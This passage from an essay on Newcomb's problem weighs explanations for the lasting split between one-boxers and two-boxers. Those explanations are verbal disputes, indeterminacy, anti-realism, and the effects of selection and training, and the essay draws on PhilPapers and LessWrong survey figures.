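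MacAskill also objects that FDT is deeply indeterminate. This objection is hard to answer because FDT has no method for working out what depends on what. If two people reason alike in some respects and differently in others, the theory needs a rule for deciding whether they run the same function.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a better answer to the charge that Newcomb's problem merely favours their theory. They agree that a game can be unfair. A predictor could pay only people who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet, but that would be no reason to adopt the rule. Newcomb's predictor pays according to the act it expects, however the player arrives at it. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they cannot yet define fairness precisely. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) later presented FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy*, with new counterexamples to both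 CDT and EDT. In one, the best option is causally dominated. A causal theorist would deny that a dominated option can be best, so the example is unlikely to persuade someone who judges acts by their effects.

### Which disagreements it explains

The difference between judging acts and judging dispositions explains why two-boxers and one-boxers disagree. It also explains why the taunt "why ain'cha rich?" has so little effect on two-boxers, who can admit that they would be richer if they had been one-boxers when the predictor examined them. It leaves open whether "rational" has different senses in "rational agent" and "rational act".

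The distinction between judging acts and judging dispositions does not explain the older dispute between Lewis and Ahmed. EDT judges acts, just as CDT does, and still recommends one box when the agent cannot see whether the million is there. Greene's framework allows for this, since an experimenter can vary acts and let the forecast vary with them, in which case the one-boxers will be richer. Schmidtz and Wright are a similar case. They would switch to two boxes if they could see inside, but someone who valued the disposition to take one box would have no reason to switch.

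Nobody knows how many one-boxers would, like Ahmed, take both boxes if the boxes were transparent, because the PhilPapers surveys did not ask about that version. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe taking both as the most common view of it. If they are right, many one-boxers are probably judging acts too. A preference for judging acts cannot by itself explain why specialists favour two boxes, because evidential theorists share that preference and take one box.

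## The explanation that the dispute is about the word "rational"

One-boxers and two-boxers agree about the payoffs, the odds and who will end up rich, so perhaps they disagree only about which choice to call rational. People use "rational" to praise both acts and the people who perform them, so the two sides may mean different things by it. If the dispute exists only because of that difference in meaning, it is verbal.

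In 1907 William James gave a famous example of a dispute that ends once people distinguish two senses of a phrase. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel faces him throughout.

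### Chalmers's test

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers proposed a test for whether a dispute is verbal that doesn't depend on defining the disputed word, which is often hard to do exactly. The parties stop using the word and look for a sentence in their remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. Roughly, a sentence is part of the dispute if reasonable people who settled it would also settle the original question. If the parties find such a sentence, their dispute was not wholly verbal; otherwise it was, with an exception for very basic words.

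When the parties to a dispute define a word differently, they can give each definition its own label. Suppose one philosopher defines freedom as the ability to do what one wants, and another defines it as the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They can replace "freedom" with "freedom₁" and "freedom₂". If they then agree about everything that involves freedom₁ and freedom₂, they were arguing only about the word "freedom". But they may still disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, which is a substantive question.

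The result can vary from one pair of people to another. Chalmers thinks that two philosophers may have a verbal dispute over a sentence about free will while two others have a real dispute over the same sentence.

### Applying the test to the boxes

Let us call an act causally rational if no alternative has a higher expected value when we hold the contents of the opaque box fixed, and evidentially rational if no alternative has a higher expected value when we calculate each act's value assuming the player does it. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, taking both boxes is causally rational by a margin of $1,000, and taking one is evidentially rational by a margin of $979,000. Both sides can accept this. Huw Price can too, even though he thinks the choice influences the contents, because the first definition stipulates that we hold them fixed.

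If the parties drop the word "rational", they can still ask which boxes the player ought to take, or which choice is best. But "ought" and "best" also have two senses. According to the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, EDT implies that rational agents choose acts at least as desirable as the alternatives, and supporters of CDT have to deny this. An act is desirable in this sense, roughly, if one would welcome the news that one was doing it. Two-boxers can admit that taking one box is more desirable in this sense and still say that taking both is better in another.

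| Word barred | What a two-boxer can say instead | What a one-boxer can say instead |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Taking both boxes is causally rational | Taking one box is evidentially rational |
| Ought | The rule of maximising U requires taking both | The rule of maximising V requires taking one |
| Best | With the contents held fixed, taking both pays $1,000 more | It is better news that the player takes one |

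Both sides accept all six sentences. Once they give up all three words, the one-boxer can still say "I'll take one" and the two-boxer "I'll take both", but these statements can both be true, just as two diners don't contradict each other when one orders soup and the other orders salad.

A philosopher who insists that there is a further fact about which choice is really rational is like somebody who knows exactly how the man and the squirrel moved but still asks whether he really went round it. Chalmers thinks that such questions concern only how people use a word, and that it would be "fetishistic" to value the answers for any other reason. He expects most philosophical terms to have several useful meanings, none of them privileged. "Rational" may well be one of these terms. If so, we should expect Lewis's standoff, because two people who use a word differently can each remain consistent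 indefinitely.

### A friend who asks for advice

Suppose a friend who cares only about money is facing the boxes and asks a one-boxer and a two-boxer for advice. The friend has learned both definitions and accepts every sentence in the table. The one-boxer says to leave the $1,000, and the two-boxer says to take it. Nobody had to act differently because of the answer about the squirrel, but the friend has to either take the money or leave it, so further definitions would not help.

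The two advisers want the same thing for their friend. The two-boxer would be delighted to learn that the friend had taken one box, since this would be a sign that it held the million, but would still advise taking both. The advisers therefore accept the same two facts but disagree about which should guide the choice. Horwich put the issue in much the same way in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* (1985), where he asked whether we should act only for the sake of what we might bring about, or whether a high correlation between the act and something desirable is motive enough. His version avoids the word "rational" but uses "should", which a determined sceptic would also want to bar.

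### "Winning" as a substitute

In the LessWrong discussion *Why one-box?*, people tried to do without the word "rational." The person who started it had suspected that two-boxing philosophers and one-boxing members of the site used words differently and had different aims. One reply said that on LessWrong a "rational decision" means "the thing that you do to win."

This definition moved the argument to the word "win", and so to the distinction between winning agents and winning decisions. When asked why anyone should care about winning decisions if the money depends on the agent's type, the writer answered that players can control what they decide now but not what they were like when the predictor examined them. The writer admitted that people could also argue at length about "control". Each word that replaced "rational" had a causal sense that suited two-boxers and a broader sense that suited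 one-boxers.

The participants identified a case in which their dispute would be verbal. A one-boxer might concede that taking both boxes is the winning decision, and say only that winning decisions are not worth caring about. The writer thought no disagreement would then remain. But another reply pointed out that two-boxers think they should actually take both boxes if they ever face them, and one-boxers on the site think they should not. The two sides therefore disagree about what to do, however they define "winning".

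### Noonan on the aim of taking both boxes

In *Two-boxing is irrational*, the philosopher Harold Noonan compares the choices by asking what the player could be aiming at. He holds that a counterfactual aim cannot justify an act on its own, and he applies this principle to committed players, who have decided what to take but have not yet taken it.

A committed one-boxer aims to get a million and does not expect to get it by taking both boxes. A committed two-boxer cannot justify taking both by the aim of getting more than nothing, because the evidence still supports the sentence "if I take one box, I will get a million". Deciding to take both leaves the probability of the million given one-boxing undefined, since the player now gives one-boxing a probability of zero, but it does not lower that probability. The only aim left is to get more than one-boxing would have paid. Noonan's principle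 rules out that aim, so he concludes that two-boxing is irrational.

He contrasts this with a case from David Hume. A farmer refuses to help his neighbour with the harvest today because he expects no help in return tomorrow, and both lose their crops. The result is unfortunate, but the farmer's idleness has an ordinary aim, a day of leisure.

Noonan concedes in a note that committed two-boxers, who believe that the opaque box is empty, must also believe that they will get nothing if they take it alone. He thinks they can consistently hold both this belief and the one about the million, because they are sure that they will not take one box. But the concession damages his argument, because the belief that they will get nothing favours taking both boxes and contains no counterfactual. Noonan therefore needs a reason to rely on the belief about the million instead. The natural reason is that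 players who found themselves taking one box after all would keep that belief and give up the other. A two-boxer will not accept that this should decide the matter, because it treats the act as evidence about what is in the box.

As Noonan recognises, two-boxers can also reject his principle and say that they care only about getting more than they would by taking one box. Spencer and Wells rely on a similar aim, getting the most actual value. The aim is easy to understand, whether or not it justifies the choice. Noonan and his opponents can therefore argue, without using the word "rational", about which aims can justify an act. However, "justify" is probably too close to "ought" to pass the test if it were applied again.

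### Words too basic to replace

Chalmers allows for this difficulty. If a language had only one moral word, people who stopped using it could not state their moral disagreements, but they might still have them. Similarly, suppose a follower of Kant and a consequentialist, who judges acts by their consequences, argue about which acts are right. If they give up "right", "ought" and every other moral word, they may agree about everything they can still say. Chalmers thinks they may still have a real disagreement, rather than one about words, that nobody can restate in more basic terms. He calls this bedrock.

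The dispute about the boxes may be of this kind. Even "which boxes to take" roughly means "which boxes I should take", so a strict ban would rule out the friend's question too.

This defence is easy to abuse, because anyone whose favourite term fails the test could claim that the term is too basic. Chalmers thinks such claims are seldom right, but he has no foolproof way of checking them. He rejects the claim for "physicalism" because people who agreed about everything else would be disagreeing only about a label. "Ought" is a better candidate, because a person who knows every fact in the table still has to decide what to do. A person who knows everything about the squirrel except what to call its situation has no such decision left to make.

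### Disagreement in plan

Allan Gibbard, who helped develop CDT, later offered an account of what such a disagreement consists in. In his lectures on ethics, *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, Gibbard (2007) treats the thought that one ought to do something as similar to a plan to do it. He builds on the philosopher G. E. Moore's argument that two people can agree on all the facts of science and still disagree about whether pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. Whichever of them is wrong need not have misunderstood a word or made a mistake in logic.

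Gibbard's account implies that one-boxers and two-boxers have incompatible plans for the same situation. One-boxers plan to leave the $1,000 if they ever face the boxes, and two-boxers plan to take it. Both sides use "ought" to express what they plan, so they use it in the same sense.

The account also explains why the diners do not disagree. For Gibbard, thinking an act is okay means ruling out preferring any alternative to it. Diners who think soup and salad are both okay pick one, but most one-boxers and two-boxers do not think the other choice is okay.

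In his *Reply to Commentators* (2022), Gibbard adds that people can disagree about which property makes something a reason without contradicting the concept of a reason. "Causally rational" and "evidentially rational" might likewise be rival answers to the question of what makes an act the one to choose. The test goes wrong if it treats them as two meanings of "rational".

Not everyone accepts an account like Gibbard's. Chalmers notes that some moral subjectivists think a moral dispute is verbal when the two sides agree on all the other facts, because they are talking about different preferences. On a similar view of Newcomb's problem, "rational" would mean "rational by my standard", and one-boxers and two-boxers could both be speaking the truth. James Dreier calls the standard objection to such relativist theories the "Problem of Disagreement", since they seem to turn real conflicts into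 misunderstandings. But even if the subjectivists are right about the word, the friend cannot follow both pieces of advice, whether or not one of the advisers must be mistaken.

### How much of the split is verbal

A merely verbal dispute should end once people notice that it is verbal. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, writes that the right response is to declare it over. Decision theorists have had separate formulas for the causal and evidential senses of "rational" since about 1980 and know that the formulas give different answers, yet specialists were still divided in 2020.

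People do sometimes keep arguing about a word because it has prestige. Chalmers interprets the argument over whether Pluto is a planet as one about how astronomers should use the word "planet". "Rational" is a compliment and "irrational" is an insult, which may explain some of the scorn on both sides.

However, the question in the PhilPapers surveys did not contain the word "rational". Some philosophers may have read it as asking which choice is rational, but most of Gardner's correspondents in 1973 said what they themselves would take. They disagreed about what to do, and no ambiguity in "rational" can explain that disagreement.

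The verbal explanation works best when one side is judging agents and the other is judging acts. Suppose a one-boxer means only that it pays to be the kind of person who takes one box, and would take both if the boxes were already on the table. This person doesn't really disagree with a two-boxer like Lewis. Greene, Yudkowsky and Soares do disagree with him, because they would leave the $1,000 behind. So does Ahmed, who judges acts, as Lewis did, but takes one box. The ambiguity of "rational" has probably made the debate longer and more bad-tempered, but it explains little of the disagreement among specialists.

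## The explanation that there is no correct answer

One-boxers and two-boxers may still disagree because the problem has no correct answer, in which case more thought will never settle it. Oesterheld (2017), in *Decision Theory and the Irrelevance of Impossible Outcomes*, notes that each side finds its own answer obvious, and asks how anyone could settle a disagreement about something so basic.

People who deny that there is a correct answer may mean different things, and each would explain the disagreement differently. One claim is that it is indeterminate which choice is rational. Another is that rationality requires both choices, so the player goes wrong either way. A broader claim is that there are no facts about what anyone should choose, in Newcomb's problem or in any other situation.

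### An indeterminate standard

Adam Bales, in *Decision-Theoretic Pluralism* (2018), argues that it is indeterminate what "rationally permissible" means, and that EDT and CDT are each one way of making it precise. The word "bald" is a familiar comparison. Nothing in its meaning fixes how few hairs a bald man may have, so we can draw the line in various places, but some men are bald wherever we draw it. Philosophers often treat a statement as determinately true if it is true on every acceptable way of drawing the line. Applied to the boxes, this gives:

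| Choice | If EDT sets the standard | If CDT sets the standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take neither box | Not permissible | Not permissible | Determinately not permissible |
| Take only the opaque box | Permissible | Not permissible | Indeterminate |
| Take both boxes | Not permissible | Permissible | Indeterminate |

On this view, only a few unusual choices lack a correct answer. EDT and CDT agree about nearly all everyday decisions, and they also agree about Newcomb's problem if the predictor is right less than 50.05 per cent of the time.

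Indeterminacy might even explain why one-boxers and two-boxers both think there is an answer. Whichever theory sets the standard, either one-boxing or two-boxing is permissible, but not both. So it is determinately true that exactly one is permissible, although there is no fact about which. Both sides would be right about that much, and their only mistake would be thinking they know which choice it is.

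But few philosophers shrug at Newcomb's problem the way people usually shrug at a borderline case of baldness. A committed causal theorist will also deny that EDT is an acceptable way of making "permissible" precise, while supporters of FDT will want to add their own theory to the list. Most people in the dispute don't accept that the rival theory is a reasonable reading of the standard, which they would have to do to accept the indeterminacy.

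### Two requirements that conflict

Suppose that rationality requires people both to follow EDT and to obey dominance. Taking both boxes then violates EDT, and taking only one violates dominance. If neither requirement overrides the other, the player faces a rational dilemma.

The logician Graham Priest has defended the possibility of rational dilemmas. *Odrzucanie* ("Rejection"; Priest 2006), an article in Polish, discusses dilemmas alongside the act of denying a claim. "You ought to take one box" and "you ought to take both" contradict each other only if we also assume that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both together, and that nobody ought to do the impossible. A believer in dilemmas can give up either principle. Priest also has the unusual option of accepting the contradiction, since he thinks some contradictions are true.

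If the player does face a dilemma, each side has a sound argument for its choice, and neither will find a flaw in the other's. Horgan's "antinomy" comes close to this idea. However, two requirements can conflict without producing a dilemma. Someone who breaks a lunch appointment to rescue a drowning child has done nothing wrong overall, because the duty to rescue outweighs the duty to keep the appointment. Nozick came to treat the two arguments in Newcomb's problem this way, giving weight to each so that the sums of money determine which prevails. A defender of the dilemma would have to show that neither argument ever outweighs the other, even if the transparent box held only one dollar.

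### No facts about what to choose

The most sweeping view is normative anti-realism, which holds that there is nothing people should do or believe. In *Realism and Rationality* (2019), Ben Garfinkel writes that if this view is true, "then no decision theory is correct". He describes the view's drawbacks and does not endorse it. The blog post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* endorses it for decision theory, and compares the debate to an argument over the best programming language. Programmers can agree about what each language does and still disagree about which is best, because they want different things from a language.

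One argument for anti-realism starts from the two sides' agreement about how players behave and how much they earn. Garfinkel points out that they disagree about a further property, whether the player *should* act that way, and it is hard to see how anyone could detect this. Garfinkel is particularly impressed by the philosopher Sharon Street's argument that natural selection shaped our intuitions about what to do but could not have selected them for matching normative facts, so it would be surprising if they did match. Both sides eventually rely on such intuitions.

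However, anti-realism also applies to choices that everybody agrees about. If there are no facts about what to choose, there is no fact even about whether someone who wants money should take $1,000 rather than nothing. An anti-realist therefore still needs another reason why people disagree about Newcomb's problem, such as the two readings of "what would have happened".

Accepting anti-realism does not seem to stop people from arguing, either. Many members of the online community around LessWrong call themselves anti-realists and still debate which decision theory is correct. Garfinkel says this puzzles him and compares it to an atheist enthusiastically following theologians' debates about which god is the true one.

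### Counting the money

An anti-realist might still hope to settle the matter by finding out which theory makes people richer. But people can count the money in more than one way. Take 1,000 players who choose one box and 1,000 who choose both, with a predictor who is right about 99 per cent of each group:

| Players compared | Average for one box | Average for two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
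| Those with a full opaque box (990 one-boxers, 10 two-boxers) | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Those with an empty opaque box (10 one-boxers, 990 two-boxers) | $0 | $1,000 |

One-boxers are richer overall, but two-boxers are richer both among players with full boxes and among players with empty ones. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Ahmed and the two-boxers each argue that only their own way of counting compares players with equal opportunities.

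Garfinkel finds the same difficulty in the prisoner's dilemma, where two suspects each decide whether to confess. Each gets one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose the two suspects reason identically and are both about to stay silent. If we imagine changing one suspect's reasoning so that they confess, that suspect goes free instead of serving a year, but if we imagine changing both suspects' reasoning, each serves five years instead of one. Which way of reasoning performs best therefore depends on which change we imagine.

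Schwarz objects to the claim that FDT outperforms its rivals in every "fair" problem. A problem is fair in this sense if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour. If "depends" is meant evidentially, EDT will often do better than FDT. Causal theorists will call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the player cannot control. Oesterheld argues more generally that there is no agreed measure for comparing decision theories, even on a single problem, and that choosing a measure is probably as hard as choosing a theory.

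One test does look neutral. Jesse Clifton and a co-author, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, say that everyone can agree it is bad to take a series of actions that one is certain will turn out worse than some alternative. *Extracting money from causal decision theorists*, by Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, describes a case in which followers of CDT seem to fail this test. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and she is right 75 per cent of the time. At least one box must contain $3, so the buyer has to think that one of them is at least 50 per cent likely to contain it. CDT therefore values buying that box at

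0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

or more, and recommends buying it. But the box that a buyer chooses contains the money only when the seller is wrong, so buyers on average get

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

A causal theorist can reply that the second calculation treats the purchase as evidence about the box, which is what the two sides disagree about. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier stage. The day before the offer, the causal theorist foresees making the purchase and losing 25 cents on average, and so would pay 20 cents to avoid the offer. The theorist then loses 20 cents for certain, and could have avoided the loss by refusing to pay on both days.

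A causal theorist can still appeal to the philosopher Brian Hedden's view, mentioned in Clifton's essay, that a person at one time and the same person at another are different decision-makers for the purposes of rationality. If so, the loss comes from two decision-makers with conflicting plans and shows no fault in either. Evidential theorists face a similar charge. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Ian Wells claims to have a sound "why ain'cha rich?" argument against EDT. Greene also does not think EDT's winnings in Newcomb's problem vindicate it, because its success does not carry over to other problems.

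There could be a correct answer even without a neutral measure. Clifton's essay discusses Occam's razor, the principle of giving more weight to simpler hypotheses. Defending the razor by its past success assumes that it will keep working, and that assumption relies on the razor itself. Yet few scientists conclude that all hypotheses are equally well supported. Clifton and the co-author think that people have to choose between decision theories in the same way, by reflecting on which principles they find most compelling, and that people can do this without being realists. If they are right, the missing measure helps explain why the dispute has lasted, whether or not one side is correct.

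### Whether a correct answer would have turned up by now

Fifty-seven years of disagreement show that Newcomb's problem has no correct answer only if, had there been one, someone would have found it by now and convinced everyone else. The history of mathematics gives reasons to doubt this. Fermat's last theorem was stated in the 1630s and not proved until the 1990s. The ancient Greeks wondered whether one could use a ruler and compass to construct a square equal in area to a given circle, and nobody proved it impossible until 1882.

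A closer parallel is the old question of how two gamblers should divide the stakes if they have to abandon a game before either has won. In 1494 Luca Pacioli divided them in proportion to the rounds each player had won so far. In 1556 Niccolò Tartaglia rejected this rule and suggested that the question was one for judges rather than mathematicians, since the players could go to court over any solution. By then people had been discussing the question in print for 62 years, slightly longer than they have been discussing Newcomb's problem.

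Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat solved it in 1654. Suppose that the stakes are 64 coins, the first player to win three rounds takes everything, and the score is two to one. Two more rounds would certainly finish the game. They could go in four equally likely ways, and the leader wins the game in three of them, so the leader should get

¾ × 64 = 48

Pacioli's rule would have given the leader about 43.

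A sceptic will reply that mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, while decision theorists don't agree on what would settle Newcomb's problem. This is a fair objection to the first two examples. The gamblers' question is harder to dismiss, because no calculation could answer it until people accepted that a player's fair share is what the player can expect to win. Unlike Pascal and Fermat, though, one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about how to work out an expectation.

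Lasting disagreement is still some evidence that there is no answer, and how strong it is depends on how likely the disagreement would be if there were one. Suppose that someone starts out thinking it equally likely that there is a correct answer and that there isn't. If there is none, they think the chance of a split lasting this long is 95 per cent. If they also think that a correct answer would have ended the dispute by now in nine cases out of ten, the probability that there is none rises to

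0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 0.90

If they think it would have done so in only four cases out of ten, the probability rises to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 0.61

The lower figure seems closer to the truth. Few people specialise in decision theory, they have no agreed test to apply, and nothing forces anyone who loses an argument about the boxes to change their mind.

### Why so few people say there is no answer

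If no answer is correct, nearly everyone who chooses a side is making a mistake, including almost all the specialists whose detailed survey answers are available. A defender of this explanation has to say why they make it.

Experience with ordinary decisions could explain the disagreement. A reader's comment on Garfinkel's post compares concepts such as "should" to "north". In most places, the direction a compass points and the direction of the pole are close enough for one word to cover both, but in Greenland they differ too much. Similarly, a person may have followed one rule of choice for years without noticing that another rule would have led to the same choices. When the two rules conflict, the familiar one seems obviously right, although its past success supports the other equally well.

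The experience of deciding may have a similar effect. Garfinkel quotes the philosopher David Enoch, who describes someone choosing between a law firm and graduate school in philosophy. Enoch says this person seems to be trying to discover the best decision, and would not feel the same way about an arbitrary choice. People who imagine standing in front of the boxes would also feel that there was a correct choice.

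An anti-realist could instead adopt non-cognitivism, the view that "take both boxes" expresses an attitude rather than describing a fact. Someone with a firm attitude about the boxes would naturally report it in a survey and ignore the option "no fact of the matter". Garfinkel reads the PhilPapers survey as showing about one anti-realist for every two realists. Some anti-realists presumably have a firm view about the boxes, just as many people who doubt that there are moral facts still condemn cruelty.

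These accounts help explain why both sides are confident, but they would do so equally well if one side were right, since people on the wrong side would have the same habits and feelings. They also don't explain why specialists favour two boxes. If neither answer is correct, specialists can't favour two boxes because they understand the problem better, so the cause must be something else about who becomes a decision theorist or what they learn.

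## The explanation from training, selection and incentives

Specialists may favour two boxes because of who becomes a decision theorist, what decision theorists learn, or what helps their careers. Any of these could tilt opinion towards two boxes whichever answer is correct. The possible causes differ in what they would explain:

| Possible cause | Would it keep the dispute going? | Would it favour two boxes? |
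|---|---|---|
| Two-boxers are more likely to specialise in decision theory | No | Yes |
| Courses rely on the founders of CDT | No | Yes |
| Referees mostly belong to the two-boxing majority | No | Yes |
| Journals prefer a new counterexample to an attempted settlement | Yes | No |
| No outside result shows that a theory is wrong | Yes | No |

If the causes that favour two-boxing were strong, they would gradually eliminate one-boxing among specialists. Between a fifth and a quarter of specialists still take one box, so these causes are probably weak, or something offsets them.

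### Whether two-boxers are more likely to specialise

Undergraduates who chose a side in 2009 favoured one box by 40 to 35, while specialists favoured two by 19 to 8. If nobody ever changed their mind, two-boxers would have to be

(19 / 8) ÷ (35 / 40) ≈ 2.7

times as likely as one-boxers to become specialists. This is a rough figure because the groups are so small. The usual 95 per cent margin of error runs from about 1.1 to 7.

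The selection could also happen in two steps. Faculty as a whole favoured two boxes by 292 to 198. Two-boxers would first need to be about 1.7 times as likely as one-boxers to join a philosophy faculty. Two-boxers on the faculty would then need to be about 1.6 times as likely as one-boxers there to specialise in decision theory.

Both ratios are plausible. Many of the one-boxers who wrote to Gardner thought that the expected values settled the problem, and people who think so are unlikely to make a career of studying it. Two-boxers have more to write about because they have to explain why rational people end up poorer. One-boxers who do care about decision theory may also work outside universities, as Yudkowsky and Soares did, so surveys of philosophy faculty don't include them.

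Some evidence suggests that the field attracts unusual people. In the 2020 survey, decision theorists were more likely than other philosophers to prefer capitalism to socialism, although courses in decision theory don't normally argue for either. The correlation was only 0.15, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

### What persuasion would predict

Good arguments for taking both boxes could produce the same figures. The invented numbers below start with 7,500 students and end with the proportions found among specialists in 2009:

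| | Selection alone | Persuasion alone |
|---|---|---|
| Students who favour one box / two boxes | 4,000 / 3,500 | 4,000 / 3,500 |
| Of these, how many become specialists | 40 / 95 | 72 / 63 |
| Specialists who switch from one box to two | 0 | 32 |
| Final opinion among specialists | 40 / 95 | 40 / 95 |

If persuasion is the whole explanation, about 44 per cent of the one-boxers who enter the field must change their minds, whereas none do if selection is the whole explanation. A survey of specialists' present opinions can't distinguish the two explanations, because the last row is the same in both columns.

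Some philosophers answered both the 2009 and 2020 surveys. Among them, one-boxing fell from 23.1 to 21.7 per cent and two-boxing from 35.0 to 33.5 per cent, so the gap barely changed. This counts against the idea that two-boxing steadily wins over established philosophers. But these respondents came from all areas of philosophy, and most had presumably finished their training before 2009. If arguments for two-boxing persuade mainly graduate students, this comparison would not show it.

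Even in a study of graduate students, researchers would have to separate the effect of good arguments from that of one-sided teaching, since both can change minds. Students taught by a committed one-boxer should move towards two-boxing if the arguments for it are better, and towards one-boxing if the teacher matters more.

### Whether the founders of CDT shaped the field

Anyone who studies CDT will probably read Gibbard, Harper and Lewis, and may adopt their support for two-boxing along with their formulas. This could explain why later specialists favour two boxes, but not why the founders did.

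If this influence were strong, philosophers who trained after CDT appeared around 1980 should be more inclined to two-box than older ones. In the 2020 survey, Newcomb's problem is not among the questions most strongly correlated with year of birth, or among those most strongly correlated with the region where people took their doctorates. Identification with Lewis rose between the two surveys, but the split between one-boxers and two-boxers at comparable departments hardly changed. These results cover the whole profession, so they do not rule out an effect on the few people who study decision theory closely.

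People who read Lewis in metaphysics and the philosophy of language provide another check. The table covers selected fields at comparable departments in 2020 and excludes people who skipped the question or did not know the problem. Respondents could list several specialisms, so the groups overlap.

| Field | Respondents | One box | Two boxes | Lead for two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 22 | 23% | 73% | 50 points |
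| Gender, race and sexuality | 13 | 23% | 54% | 31 points |
| Social and political philosophy | 62 | 19% | 48% | 29 points |
| Philosophy of language | 100 | 25% | 47% | 22 points |
| Philosophy of mind | 96 | 25% | 45% | 20 points |
| Epistemology | 129 | 32% | 47% | 15 points |
| Metaphysics | 123 | 32% | 44% | 12 points |
| Normative ethics | 102 | 32% | 42% | 10 points |
| Philosophy of religion | 15 | 33% | 40% | 7 points |
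| Philosophy of cognitive science | 50 | 32% | 36% | 4 points |
| Aesthetics | 14 | 29% | 21% | −8 points |
| Greek and Roman philosophy | 17 | 41% | 29% | −12 points |

Across all fields at these departments, two-boxing led by 15 points. The lead was slightly larger among philosophers of language and slightly smaller among metaphysicians, so a general education in Lewis's philosophy does not seem to make people two-boxers. Training in CDT also does not easily explain the answers of social and political philosophers. Few of them can have had much of it, yet about 30 took two boxes and 12 took one, a split nearly as lopsided as that among decision theorists.

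The smallest groups are too small to show much. Among specialists in Greek and Roman philosophy, one-boxers outnumber two-boxers by seven to five. If specialists in this field actually favored two boxes by 60 to 40, a group of 12 would still include at least seven one-boxers about one time in six. With more than two dozen fields to compare, we should expect a few such reversals.

A contributor to LessWrong guessed that aestheticians and historians of philosophy take one box more often because they have had less contact with analytic philosophy, where most of the debate has taken place. He admitted that philosophers of gender, race and sexuality did not fit this pattern.

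Philosophers might also adopt the view they think most of their colleagues hold. *What do philosophers believe?* describes a further survey, which found that philosophers are often quite wrong about how opinion in the profession is divided. A student may therefore be conforming to a majority that exists among specialists but not in the profession as a whole.

### Theists, physicalists and virtue ethicists

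In 2009, most theists who chose a side took one box, while atheists favoured two. Theists may find it easier to accept a predictor who is almost never wrong. Two-boxers were also more likely to be physicalists, who hold that the mind is entirely physical. Decision theorists were more often atheists and physicalists than other faculty, so their religious opinions might partly explain their answers.

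This could account for only a small part of the specialists' lean. According to PhilPeople, 19 per cent of the philosophers surveyed in 2020 were theists and 67 per cent were atheists, so theists were about 22 per cent of those who took a side. Suppose, generously, that 60 per cent of theists take one box and 60 per cent of atheists take two. The proportion of two-boxers is then

0.22 × 0.4 + 0.78 × 0.6 ≈ 0.56

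In a field with no theists, it would be 0.60, only four percentage points higher. The actual gap in 2020 between specialists and other philosophers who chose a side was about 24 points.

The 2020 survey suggests a connection with ethics. Virtue ethicists, who put a person's character at the centre of morality, favoured one box by 112 to 100. That is 53 per cent, compared with 44 per cent of all philosophers who chose either one box or both. People who already judge character before acts may be more willing to ask what kind of person finds the million. Communitarians, who stress a person's ties to a community, also favoured one box, by 84 to 67, but it is harder to see why their political views should matter. With so many pairs of questions to compare, some correlations will have no interesting explanation.

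### Referees and journals

Two-boxing referees could make it harder to publish an argument for one box without intending to, if they find its conclusion implausible and so examine its steps more severely. Of the 45 specialists who chose a side in 2020, 35 were two-boxers. If an editor picked two of these 45 at random, the probability that both would be two-boxers is

35/45 × 34/44 ≈ 0.60

The probability that both referees would be one-boxers is about 0.05, so a paper defending one-boxing would face two opponents much more often than a paper defending two-boxing. This matters only if referees' own answers influence their judgement, and the evidence on that from the history of FDT is mixed.

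Schwarz says that he refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and recommended accepting it after major revisions, but the editors rejected it because it still had serious problems after an earlier round of review. He thought that it made a significant point but criticised its clarity, its arguments and its treatment of existing work. So he was willing to see the paper published even though he rejected its theory, and he might have made the same complaints about the writing if the paper had defended CDT.

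Levinstein and Soares's paper on FDT later appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal in the field. Ahmed, Price, Horgan and Greene have also published arguments for one-boxing. Journals have clearly not excluded one-boxers, although nobody has compared how often they reject papers from each side.

A preference for new counterexamples more plausibly explains why the dispute continues. Ahmed's bets on the past, Spencer's game with the envelope and Oesterheld and Conitzer's boxes for sale each gave other philosophers something to answer. A philosopher can publish a paper by designing a new case, but has to find a premise that both sides accept to end the dispute. But philosophers use counterexamples in every field, including some where opinion has moved. On PhilPeople's measure of swing, non-classical logic gained 6.7 points on classical logic at comparable departments between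 2009 and 2020.

Decision theorists also get little practical feedback on whether their theories are right. A wrong theory of loads may lead an engineer to build a bridge that falls down, but a philosopher can hold the wrong theory of Newcomb's problem without losing anything, because EDT and CDT agree about nearly every choice the philosopher will ever face. People on the wrong side, whichever it is, therefore have one less reason to reconsider, though this doesn't give anyone a reason to prefer two boxes.

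### The opposite majority on LessWrong

Members of LessWrong, who have discussed decision theory for years, favour one box by a much wider margin than specialists favour two. Of the 1,183 people in the site's 2012 survey, 726 (61.4 per cent) would take one box and 78 (6.6 per cent) would take two. The other 379 were unsure, did not understand the problem or left the question blank.

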